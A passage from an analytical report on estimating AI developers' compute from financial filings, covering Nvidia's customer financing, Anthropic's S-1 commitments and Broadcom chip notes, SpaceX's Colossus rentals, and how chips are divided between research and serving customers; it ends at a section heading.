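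Nvidia's equity investments are better evidence for the critics, because customers can spend that money now. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of about $272 billion for the nine months to October 2026, including $107.6 billion in the last quarter. If OpenAI and the neoclouds had received the full $37 billion and spent it all on Nvidia equipment during that period, directly or through cloud companies, the money would have covered about 14 percent of those sales.

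Borrowing increases the effect. If the neoclouds borrowed $4 for every dollar Nvidia invested, the $7 billion invested in them would support $35 billion of purchases. With OpenAI's $30 billion, the total would be $65 billion, or 24 percent of sales. Nvidia's stakes in other customers, including Anthropic, could push the share higher. These calculations assume that Nvidia had paid everything it promised and that none of the purchases would have happened without its money, so they probably overstate the effect of the investments they include.

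Nvidia's sales to customers other than hyperscalers are growing faster than its sales to hyperscalers, which fits the critics' account. In the July quarter, revenue from AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises rose 138 percent from a year earlier, compared with 102 percent for hyperscalers. But that group includes many customers that Nvidia does not finance, and some of its demand comes from hyperscalers that rent from neoclouds.

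Nvidia replies that customers need the chips and that others would use them if one cut back. Kress, its CFO, told analysts in August that AI labs would provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year, and that the company's platform could serve others if the labs' plans changed. On December 1 she said that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Kress has an obvious interest in saying so, and a shortage today is weak evidence of demand in 2029 because some buyers depend on money that investors could stop providing.

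An estimate of present compute, though, should depend on whether the chips exist and are running, not on whether demand will last. A chip that a neocloud bought with Nvidia's money does as many calculations as one that Microsoft bought with its own.

The telecom boom shows that equipment a supplier has sold may not be in use. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a wireless-network company that went bankrupt in 2001. In the lawsuit that followed, US courts found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment well before Winstar needed it, so that Lucent could report higher sales. The equipment was real, but anyone who used Lucent's revenue to estimate the size of Winstar's working network would have overestimated it.

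A chip maker could do the same by pressing a customer it finances to accept deliveries early. Chips can also sit idle for less suspicious reasons, such as a delayed building or power connection. Epoch assumed that only 69 percent of the computing power Google owned was running at the end of 2025. Outsiders should therefore check sales to supplier-funded customers against data centers with working power. The source of the money doesn't affect how much compute running chips provide.

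### How far to discount an announcement

The deals changed in different directions after their first announcement or disclosure:

| Deal | Early figure | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment in OpenAI | Up to $100 billion, alongside 10 gigawatts | Replaced by an investment of $30 billion |
| Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio | $250 billion for 10 gigawatts, in press reports | Up to $105 billion for 4.25 gigawatts, with the rest optional or dropped |
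| AMD's warrants for OpenAI | Up to 160 million shares for 6 gigawatts | Mostly unearned, because deliveries were due to start only in late 2026 |
| Google's lease guarantees | $6.5 billion in September 2025 | $43.8 billion in mid-2026 |
| Nvidia's cloud service agreements | $26 billion in October 2025 | $29 billion in July 2026 |

The two figures that shrank most came from a letter of intent and from reports of unfinished talks. The final amounts were 30 and 42 percent of the original ceilings. Both deals involved Nvidia and OpenAI, so those percentages are a poor basis for a standard discount. The amounts that companies disclosed in their accounts held up better, and Google's grew because it kept signing new guarantees.

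A more useful discount depends on what the parties have signed and when each part can begin:

expected new capacity by a given date = signed capacity due by then × chance of meeting the conditions on time

This leaves out options and anything that exists only in a letter of intent. It also means an announcement adds nothing to current compute until someone has installed the chips.

The Ohio campus's expected capacity at the end of 2026 is zero. Suppose 1 of the 4.25 signed gigawatts is due by the end of 2028 and has a 60 percent chance of being ready by then. An outsider should add 0.6 gigawatts to a forecast for that date, not the 10 gigawatts in the first reports. The other 3.25 signed gigawatts belong in forecasts for later years, and the optional 3.8 gigawatts should stay out until Nvidia and OpenAI commit to them.

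## Anthropic's share-offering documents as a test case

Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company has to file a Form S-1, a registration statement that includes its accounts and main contracts. Anthropic filed one on October 26 and amended it at least three times in November (Anthropic, 2026). The filings let outsiders compare Anthropic's capital spending with what it had promised to pay landlords, chip suppliers and cloud companies.

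### Capex next to commitments

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Microsoft's forecast capex for 2026 averages about that much per day.

If Anthropic had spent all of its capex on chips at $36,000 each, it would have bought about 13,000. Epoch AI estimates that the company was already using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so an estimate based on capex would miss nearly all of its compute.

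| Measure | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | $0.482 billion | First half of 2026 |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $8.945 billion | First half of 2026 |
| Fixed or minimum purchase commitments | $265.6 billion | June 30, 2026 |
| Signed leases not yet started | $321.4 billion | June 30, 2026 |
| All purchase and lease obligations | $900.9 billion | September 30, 2026, plus later agreements |
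| Part of the $900.9 billion due within a year | $70.7 billion | 12 months after September 30, 2026 |

The expense figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026), and the last two rows come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic's bill for the compute it was already using was almost 19 times its capex.

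Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet started came to $329.1 billion on the same date, about the same as Anthropic's. These footnote totals alone are a poor basis for comparing the companies' size, because Anthropic's probably includes much of the hardware. Anthropic leases chips as well as buildings, while Microsoft buys the equipment for its leased buildings.

Under its newer approach, which it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and places them in dedicated buildings that other companies operate for it. Global Data Center Hub quotes the strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic may therefore lease a building before anyone has ordered the chips for it.

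Anthropic expects more of its infrastructure spending to be capex and leases in future. Its capex could then rise sharply just because it was buying equipment it would previously have rented. An outsider who took the rise as a measure of growth would overestimate how much compute Anthropic was adding.

### Why the headlines ranged from $276 billion to $900.9 billion

News reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments, even when they drew on the same document.

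| Headline figure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $276 billion | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases, with one large contract at its maximum |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus an estimate for later chips |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion, then $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, including agreements signed after September 30 |

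The $475 billion and $750 billion figures come from *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The first includes $389.9 billion for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. That amount equals the minimums for the first three in the October filing plus the maximum for SpaceXAI, so "at least" is wrong for the SpaceXAI portion. The $750 billion matches the $475 billion plus a $125.2 billion chip lease and $150 billion for chips that Anthropic expects to use later.

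Those later chips are Google's TPUs, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates they will cost $125–150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity arrives. It left this estimate out of its table of obligations. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added it to $417 billion of other commitments.

Forlini dated the $417 billion to December 31, 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the accounts. On that date, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started, or about $105 billion in total. Using Forlini's date would put most of the growth in commitments in the wrong year.

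The October filing left the overall total blank. Global Data Center Hub reported $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases at the end of June, and about $245 billion of minimum obligations added since. These come to about $832 billion, but Global Data Center Hub warned that the filing's measures overlap. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the November 2 amendment gave the total as $895.4 billion. Eight days later the figure was $900.9 billion.

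Anthropic could spend more than $900.9 billion. If that figure still excludes the TPU estimate, adding the estimate would bring the total to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

### When the payments fall due

Less than 8 percent of the $900.9 billion falls due in the first 12 months. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments, the yearly averages are:

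- $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026
- about $117 billion from then until the end of 2030
- about $30 billion from 2031 to 2045

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year at that pace. The payments due over the next 12 months are 1.8 times that annual figure. They are only a rough guide to how fast its compute will grow, because some will pay for buildings before the chips are running and Anthropic can spend more than its minimums.

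The payments due after 2030 are much less useful for estimating chips. If Anthropic spread its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft evenly, about $118 billion of them would fall after 2030. Much of the other $330 billion due after 2030 is probably for buildings and power, although some chip leases will also run that long. Global Data Center Hub found that some power and data-center agreements last 20 years, while Anthropic's equipment leases from Broadcom last five. A building Anthropic leases until 2045 could hold several generations of chips.

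### What Anthropic can cancel

The largest contracts have very different exit terms:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud services | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
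| Broadcom, TPU lease | $125.2 billion | Five years | Certain defaults could make much of the rent due at once |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the November figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic owes all three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it generally has to pay the difference.

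The SpaceXAI figure is much less firm. Zinner explains that Anthropic can't cancel those agreements until their initial periods end in January and March 2027. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as the initial periods ended, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December on, less than a fifth of the headline amount.

Even if all five contracts count in full toward the $900.9 billion, they account for only $521.9 billion. At least $379 billion must belong to other agreements, such as data-center leases and contracts with smaller cloud companies. An outsider who knew only the five largest deals would miss about 40 percent of the total.

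AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) grouped the contracts it could identify according to their cancellation terms. Of Anthropic's $671.5 billion in contracts, it classified $441.7 billion as non-cancelable and $218 billion as partly cancelable. It counted $730.4 billion for OpenAI, but most of those contracts had no public cancellation terms. Outsiders can therefore separate firm commitments from possible ones much better for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

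Compute that Anthropic must pay for may still arrive late. Sean noted that Microsoft had told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late. Anthropic's ability to pay is a smaller worry in the short term, because at the end of September it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it owed for the following year.

### How Broadcom finances the chip rent

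Broadcom, which helps Google design TPUs, has agreed to let Anthropic put off paying for some of the chips it leases. The arrangement works like this:

1. A subsidiary of Anthropic leases TPU equipment for five years and owes a fee every quarter.
2. Instead of paying a fee in cash, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later. The notes can cover up to $42 billion of fees.
3. The notes normally carry 9 percent interest a year. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash.
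4. Broadcom can bring in a financing partner, and the notes can convert into Anthropic shares.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't draw any of the $42 billion as cash. The interest rate rises from 9 percent to 13 percent for notes Anthropic issues during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

Suppose Anthropic uses notes to cover $1 billion of rent and leaves the debt outstanding for five years:

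$1 billion × (1 + 0.09 ÷ 4)²⁰ ≈ $1.56 billion

At 13 percent, it would owe about $1.90 billion. The number of chips would be the same in both cases, so an outsider who estimated chips from the growing debt would count interest as hardware.

The notes could also make Anthropic's compute look smaller than it is. If the $125.2 billion of rent were spread evenly, each quarter's fee would be about $6.3 billion, and the notes could cover nearly seven quarters. During that time, Anthropic's cash payments for these chips could be close to zero even if all of them were running. Its expenses would be a better guide because they would still have to include the cost of using the chips.

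*Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, reported that Anthropic had not sold any notes when it filed and did not expect to before its share offering. Anthropic had already placed cash in a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Some defaults could make it harder for Anthropic to use the notes just when much of the rent came due, so the $42 billion may not be available in a crisis.

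The notes cover rent but not the purchase of the chips. On the day Anthropic filed its S-1, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a new special-purpose vehicle that will use $63 billion of financing to buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries should start in 2027.

Broadcom will support the value of the equipment up to the amount of the senior debt, which is repaid first. Meta gave a similar guarantee for Hyperion as its tenant. Because the supplier takes on the risk in this case, outsiders need to look for the guarantee in Broadcom's accounts.

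If this vehicle's chips are part of the $125.2 billion lease, the rent, the $63 billion of financing and the notes all relate to the same equipment. Adding the three would count that equipment more than once and give $230 billion, nearly twice the rent. The rent also includes interest, as xAI's payments to Valor do.

### Google and Amazon on both sides of the contracts

Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, sell it compute and run data centers that house the chips it uses. Both also buy its AI models.

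| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought under 2026 agreements | About $10.0 billion | About $5.0 billion |
| Further financing available | Up to $20 billion | Up to $15 billion |
| Main condition for further financing | Revenue targets and terms in other compute contracts | Compute-capacity milestones |
| Limit on its ownership stake | 14.99 percent | 12 percent |
| Minimum that Anthropic will pay it | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion |

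Google's further financing falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic had drawn none of the financing by the end of June.

These circular deals are large, but the two companies' investments are small next to the contracts. Their purchases of about $15 billion of shares equal 6 percent of the $231.3 billion that Anthropic must pay them. If Anthropic also drew all the further financing, the figure would rise to 22 percent. Anthropic will have to get most of the money from customers and other investors.

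Amazon's older loans make the cash flows harder to follow. Anthropic still owes Amazon $6.2 billion on interest-free loans, because converting them into shares would have taken Amazon above its ownership limit. Zinner found that Amazon can recover the money by paying less under some of its commercial agreements with Anthropic, so part of the debt could be repaid without a visible cash transfer.

The value of Amazon's stake is an even worse guide to compute. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) reports that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion on September 30, more than twice Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon. Most of that value comes from a rise in Anthropic's valuation, which Anthropic can't spend on chips. The two companies' valuations of the same notes also differed by $15.7 billion.

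Anthropic can draw Amazon's further financing in steps of $5 billion as it reaches the capacity milestones, so a draw would show that more compute had arrived. But the published contract leaves out the size of each milestone, so outsiders would learn when the capacity arrived but not how much.

### What outsiders could have known before October

Anthropic had already announced some of its largest commitments, including $50 billion for American infrastructure and $30 billion for Microsoft cloud services in November 2025, and more than $100 billion for Amazon services in April 2026. These three come to at least $180 billion, or a fifth of the total in the November amendment.

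Anthropic (2026) announced only "multiple gigawatts" of capacity from Google's and Broadcom's chips, starting in 2027, and gave no price. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* found that Broadcom gave the capacity as 3.5 gigawatts in an April filing. That number covers future chips, but it is more useful for estimating compute than most of the dollar totals that followed.

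Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, including about $35 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. The rest helped pay for five data centers from Fluidstack, a cloud and data-center company, reportedly in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. *Anthropic's S-1*, Augment's attempt to reconstruct the accounts before Anthropic published them, described an earlier vehicle that would buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic.

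Someone who collected all this could account for much of the total. Before the public filing, The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* had counted 57 percent of the later total, though the two figures may cover different things. Press reports could also mislead. Zinner had cited a report of a $200 billion, five-year commitment to Google, while the October filing gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over about seven years, though it is unclear whether both figures refer to the same agreements.

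Anthropic's filing revealed more about the terms of its deals than about which deals existed. It separated minimums from maximums and showed when payments fall due. It also disclosed that $5.0 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter compute came from short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones.

That detail affects any estimate based on Anthropic's compute bill. If short-term compute cost 50 percent more per chip than long-term compute, applying the long-term price to the whole $9.86 billion would overestimate the number of chips by about 20 percent.

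Even the S-1 doesn't name every supplier. Akamai, an internet-services company, disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it over seven years, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of Akamai in Anthropic's prospectus. Cape Fear checked 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both sides named in their filings. SpaceX called Anthropic "Customer B" in a quarterly report, and Alphabet called it "a private company".

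### What the documents leave out

Anthropic does not disclose how many chips it has in use. Its lease with Broadcom might have allowed a good estimate, but Anthropic removed the price of each pod, a large group of connected chips, from the published contract, so even an outsider who knows the rent has to guess that price. Anthropic says it is short of compute, which suggests that it puts new chips to work quickly, but outsiders can't work out the number of chips from that.

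The documents don't give a full list of locations either. Anthropic names some of its suppliers, but a large cloud contract can draw on many data centers, which other customers also use.

The split of compute between research and serving customers matters most for judging how quickly a developer can improve its models, but the accounts don't show it. Kahn reported $2.4 billion for serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion of "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development. These total $12.1 billion, well above the $8.945 billion that Anthropic spent on all compute and infrastructure. At least one of the two figures must include other costs, perhaps researchers' pay, so their ratio would not show how Anthropic divides its chips.

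## Owner, tenant and user of the same chips

Anthropic's filings show what it has agreed to pay for compute, but most of the chips it uses belong to other companies, which count them too. The question "whose compute is it?" can have as many as five answers:

- the legal owner of the chips
- the company that records the chips as an asset in its accounts
- the cloud operator, which runs the machines and decides who may use them
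- the tenant, which pays for the computing
- the team whose work runs on the chips

When Microsoft runs its office software on servers it bought, one company buys the chips, records them as assets, pays for them and uses them. Valor bought the chips that xAI rents from it, but SpaceX records them as its own. If some of them are in the space that SpaceX now rents to Anthropic, Anthropic pays for them and uses them. Three companies could then claim the same chips, and an outsider who added up the claims would count each of those chips three times.

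### The layers of Stargate Abilene

Different companies develop, lease and use Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips. Crusoe (2025) announced that it was developing the eight buildings in a $15 billion joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl and with Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data-center investment firm. The Decoder reported that Oracle leases the site for 15 years. Siegler, a technology commentator, thought OpenAI was probably paying Oracle mainly with money from SoftBank, an OpenAI investor.

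An outsider reading the early financing documents would not have found OpenAI's compute. In *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), Kirkland & Ellis described a $2.3 billion construction loan for the project's first 206 megawatts and a long-term lease with a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". The tenant was Oracle. The law firm linked the site to Stargate but did not name the company that would own the chips or the one that would use them.

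A landlord can also finish buildings well before the chips in them are running. Satellite images from March 24, 2026 showed four buildings that looked complete, and Epoch AI at first estimated that the campus had about 510,000 H100-equivalents. On April 22 Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, only about two buildings' worth. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now puts the March figure at 255,000 and dates the 509,000 figure to late May. For about two months, the landlord seemed to have twice as much finished space as OpenAI had in operation.

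In September Oracle told investors it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts, to its customer. Epoch takes this to mean the chips were installed, because Oracle owns the chips but not the buildings. It estimates that the last two buildings were running by November 1, which would bring the campus to 1.02 million H100-equivalents. That is 58 percent of the compute Epoch thinks OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

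An outsider can't identify a campus's user from its developer and town alone. In March 2026 Crusoe announced another campus in Abilene, a 900-megawatt site for Microsoft. Once that campus opened, crediting all of Crusoe's Abilene capacity to OpenAI would overstate OpenAI's capacity there by roughly a factor of two. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI would use all of Stargate's US sites, but SoftBank was to own the hardware at two of them and Oracle at the rest.

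### Epoch's ownership rule

Epoch AI intends its dataset of chip owners to show which companies control the world's AI compute. It assigns ownership "informally without strict legal/financial criteria" and advises against using the figures to value a company's assets. Epoch credits a technology company with all the chips at a site it owns jointly with a data-center developer or outside investors. Chips that a company rents from a cloud provider are credited to the provider.

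Colossus 2 therefore counts as xAI's, although outside investors own part of it, and the chips at Abilene count as Oracle's.

This is a sensible way to deal with special-purpose vehicles. Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of the Hyperion venture, but Meta will decide which models to train there. The rule also makes the estimate independent of accounting judgments, such as whether xAI's deal with Valor counted as a sale. Because each chip has only one owner, Epoch can add up the companies' totals without counting a chip twice.

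Ownership data is a misleading guide to who can train a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it because they rent their chips, yet Epoch estimates that together they were using about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the 2.3 million that Meta owned.

Who controls the chips also depends on the contract. A cloud provider can't give a tenant's chips to someone else during a firm multi-year agreement, so the tenant has more say over them than the owner until it ends. If either side can leave on 90 days' notice, the owner can take the chips back fairly soon. Both cases look the same in the ownership data.

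Resale makes the cloud operator hard to identify. When Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud and then rents them out to a customer, Epoch's rule is to attribute the chips to the neocloud, even though Microsoft chooses the customer.

Anthropic's chip leases will be harder to attribute. A vehicle that is neither a technology company nor a cloud provider will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. Epoch AI has so far credited all TPUs to Google, but planned to reconsider once Broadcom began selling them to other customers. Crediting the leased chips to Anthropic would best fit the dataset's purpose, since Anthropic will decide what runs on them. If Epoch credited any TPUs among them to Google, it would overstate Google's fleet and understate Anthropic's.

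### SpaceX rents its chips to rivals

Until 2026, xAI was the exception among independent AI developers because it owned most of the compute it used. That changed after SpaceX acquired it. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, a total of nearly $45 billion by May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

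The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* quoted SpaceX's aim to "monetize unused compute capacity". At the same time, SpaceX was training its own model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2, according to the passage from its share-offering document that Willison (2026) reproduced.

Google then agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with ordinary processors and memory, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute* reported that Google could end the agreement if SpaceX failed to deliver the promised number of chips by September 30.

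Google already owned more AI compute than any other company, and it runs a cloud business. It could use the SpaceX chips for its own models or rent them to customers, so outsiders can't identify the user from the tenant's name alone.

Colossus 1 shows how a data center can move from one developer's compute total to another's. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's capacity at 276,000 H100-equivalents both before and after Anthropic took over around June 1. A satellite image from mid-June showed no major changes since February. The site had cost an estimated $12.9 billion to build and equip. The new contract did not change anyone's past capex, but SpaceX began to record revenue from it and Anthropic began to record an expense.

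If the transfer had happened at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI's estimated compute would have fallen from 635,000 to 359,000 H100-equivalents, and Anthropic's would have risen from 1.19 million to about 1.47 million. Anthropic's estimate would have gone from about twice SpaceXAI's to about four times.

Outsiders therefore need to know when each company used the site as well as who uses it now. Epoch AI's table of the largest data centers over time lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, almost two years before Anthropic rented it, because the label describes the current user. A reader who took the label to mean the user in 2024 would credit Anthropic with 100,000 H100-equivalents that xAI was using, nearly half of Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's total at the end of that year.

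The compute SpaceX has kept for itself is harder to estimate. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's share at roughly 325,000 chips across both sites. Colossus 1 has about 225,000, which leaves around 100,000 at Colossus 2. If those are GB200s, they equal about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI converts Google's 110,000 chips to about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

For Colossus 2 as a whole, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gave 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August. A newer list by Epoch AI gives 1.475 million, which leads to this rough account for late 2026:

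| | Thousands of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 276 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475 |
| Rented to Anthropic, Colossus 1 | −276 |
| Rented to Anthropic, Colossus 2 | −250 |
| Rented to Google | −280 |
| Left for SpaceXAI and others | 945 |

At the end of 2025 the two sites had 554,000 H100-equivalents, all for xAI. SpaceX's fleet has more than tripled since then, but the part left for xAI has grown by only about 70 percent. An outsider relying on SpaceX's capex would greatly overestimate how fast its AI lab was expanding.

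Even 945,000 is probably too high. The remainder also has to serve Reflection AI and Cursor. Reflection AI is a developer that pays SpaceX $150 million a month, and Cursor is a coding company that SpaceX bought in 2026 and whose staff develop models with SpaceXAI. More importantly, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month by December, 2.5 times the May figure. At the same price per chip, Anthropic would be renting 1.3 million H100-equivalents and SpaceX would have fewer than 200,000 left. That seems too few for a company training frontier models. Anthropic is probably paying more per chip, or some of the capacity may be in buildings missing from Epoch's count.

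Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. That figure combines revenue from computing leases with revenue from Cursor and SpaceX's own chatbot, Grok, so it can't be used alone to work out how much SpaceX earns from leases.

### Dividing the chips inside Google and Meta

SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic under a contract with a monthly payment. When Google moves chips from advertising to its AI lab, Google DeepMind, there is no contract or payment. No lender or landlord is involved either, so even a complete set of financing documents would not show the change.

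The 46 percent of Google's working chips that Epoch assigns to DeepMind is an estimate of this internal split. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. The other half served Google's own products and research. DeepMind's work falls in both halves, because Google Cloud also runs the Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI therefore estimates DeepMind's share of each half separately:

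DeepMind's share = (50% × 35%) + (50% × 57%) = 46%

Epoch bases the 35 percent on the size of rival businesses. Google Cloud's half was probably somewhat under 2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch thinks Anthropic led the market for business customers and used fewer than 1 million to serve all its users, so Google probably needed fewer than that for its business customers. That makes a share above 50 percent unlikely, but Epoch's range runs from 20 to 61 percent.

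The evidence for the 57 percent is more indirect. Alphabet reports a cost line called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mainly of shared AI research and development. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, nearly 90 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development that year. DeepMind also pays less for its compute, because it uses Google's own chips and no outside cloud company takes a profit. Epoch infers that DeepMind used roughly 1 million H100-equivalents for research alone. But the cost line also includes staff, legal costs and philanthropy, and Alphabet doesn't disclose how much of it is spent on chips.

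The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that training at DeepMind takes about 40 percent of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because training would then take up four-fifths of the half that Google keeps for itself, leaving 10 percent of the total for advertising, search, self-driving cars and Gemini's consumer users. The two figures may measure different things, since Google didn't say whether its half referred to power, money or computing speed.

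Google probably had 3.42 million H100-equivalents running. Epoch puts DeepMind's overall share at 32 to 67 percent, which would be about 1.1 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The low end is less compute than Anthropic had, and the high end is well above OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million. Each ten percentage points of share equals about 340,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of Colossus 1.

Meta presents a similar problem. Epoch estimates that it had 1.72 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 and gives Meta Superintelligence Labs 52 percent of them, with a range of 33 to 81 percent. Most of the rest chose posts and advertisements for Meta's social networks. Adding about 91,000 rented H100-equivalents brings the lab's total to 1 million. (The figures are the midpoints of simulations, so they don't add up exactly.)

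Meta has revealed a little about how it divides its capex, but not how it divides its chips. In early 2025 it said that most of the year's capex would go to its "core business", which includes recommendation systems as well as spending unrelated to AI. If 70 percent of capex went to AI, the other 30 percent would count as core business, and recommendation systems would need only another 21 percent of capex to make a majority. That is 30 percent of AI spending. If all the capex went to AI, recommendation systems would have to take more than half of it.

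A supplier's accounts are more informative about Meta's rented chips than Meta's own. Meta had signed a contract with CoreWeave worth about $2.3 billion a year. But in early 2026 only two customers each made up more than 10 percent of CoreWeave's revenue, and Epoch is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta's share was then no more than 10 percent, so it was paying at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full contract rate. An estimate based on the full contract value would have counted chips Meta didn't have yet.

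### Research or serving customers

A developer's total still combines chips for research and training with chips that serve customers. The research share matters most for the pace of AI research, including research that AI systems do, but the cloud bill can be the same however the developer divides its chips.

Some AI models are served on chips that their developer doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on a fleet that Epoch AI thinks could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's. OpenAI didn't pay for that compute in 2025, and Epoch leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Anthropic does pay when cloud companies run its models for their customers, so Epoch includes that compute, which was roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total. Adding Microsoft's chips could raise OpenAI's total to almost 2.2 million H100-equivalents, but OpenAI couldn't reassign those chips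 to research.

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's split between research and training and serving customers than about any other developer's, mainly from press reports of its spending. For 2024, Epoch AI cites reports of $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for serving customers, which puts research and training at 69 percent of the total. For 2025, Epoch AI found that the split was roughly even.

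| OpenAI | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, H100-equivalents | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 4.5 times |
| Share for research and training | 69% | 50% | |
| Research and training, H100-equivalents | 265,000 | 870,000 | 3.3 times |

If these shares are right, OpenAI's research compute grew much more slowly than its total. The calculation applies each year's spending split to the chips OpenAI had in December, though the split that month may have differed from the split for the whole year. Another analysis by Epoch AI assumes that serving customers took 40 percent of OpenAI's compute, not half. That would give research about 1.05 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly four times as many as a year earlier.

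Labs use research compute for more than training the models they release. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Much of the rest goes to experiments, which tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so a lab can do less arithmetic than one would expect from its number of research chips.

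The split can change the ranking of developers. DeepMind probably had slightly less total compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025. But if it used about 1 million H100-equivalents for research, it had more research compute than OpenAI, assuming OpenAI split its compute evenly between research and other uses. Epoch considers this quite plausible, though its evidence is the same Alphabet cost line that combines spending on chips and salaries.

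Rental contracts occasionally indicate how the chips will be used. The Deep Dive reported that Anthropic would use the SpaceX chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers. The deal could still help Anthropic's research, because moving customers' requests to Colossus could free chips elsewhere for experiments. To measure the effect, an outsider would need to know how Anthropic divided all its chips between research and serving customers before and after the deal.

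OpenAI's spending plan for 2026 has the same gap. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. If half of the money went to research and training in both years, spending on them would rise from about $8 billion to $25 billion. If the 2026 share were 30 percent, it would be $15 billion, and OpenAI would still pay its cloud providers $50 billion in total.

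## Converting dollars into chips without counting twice

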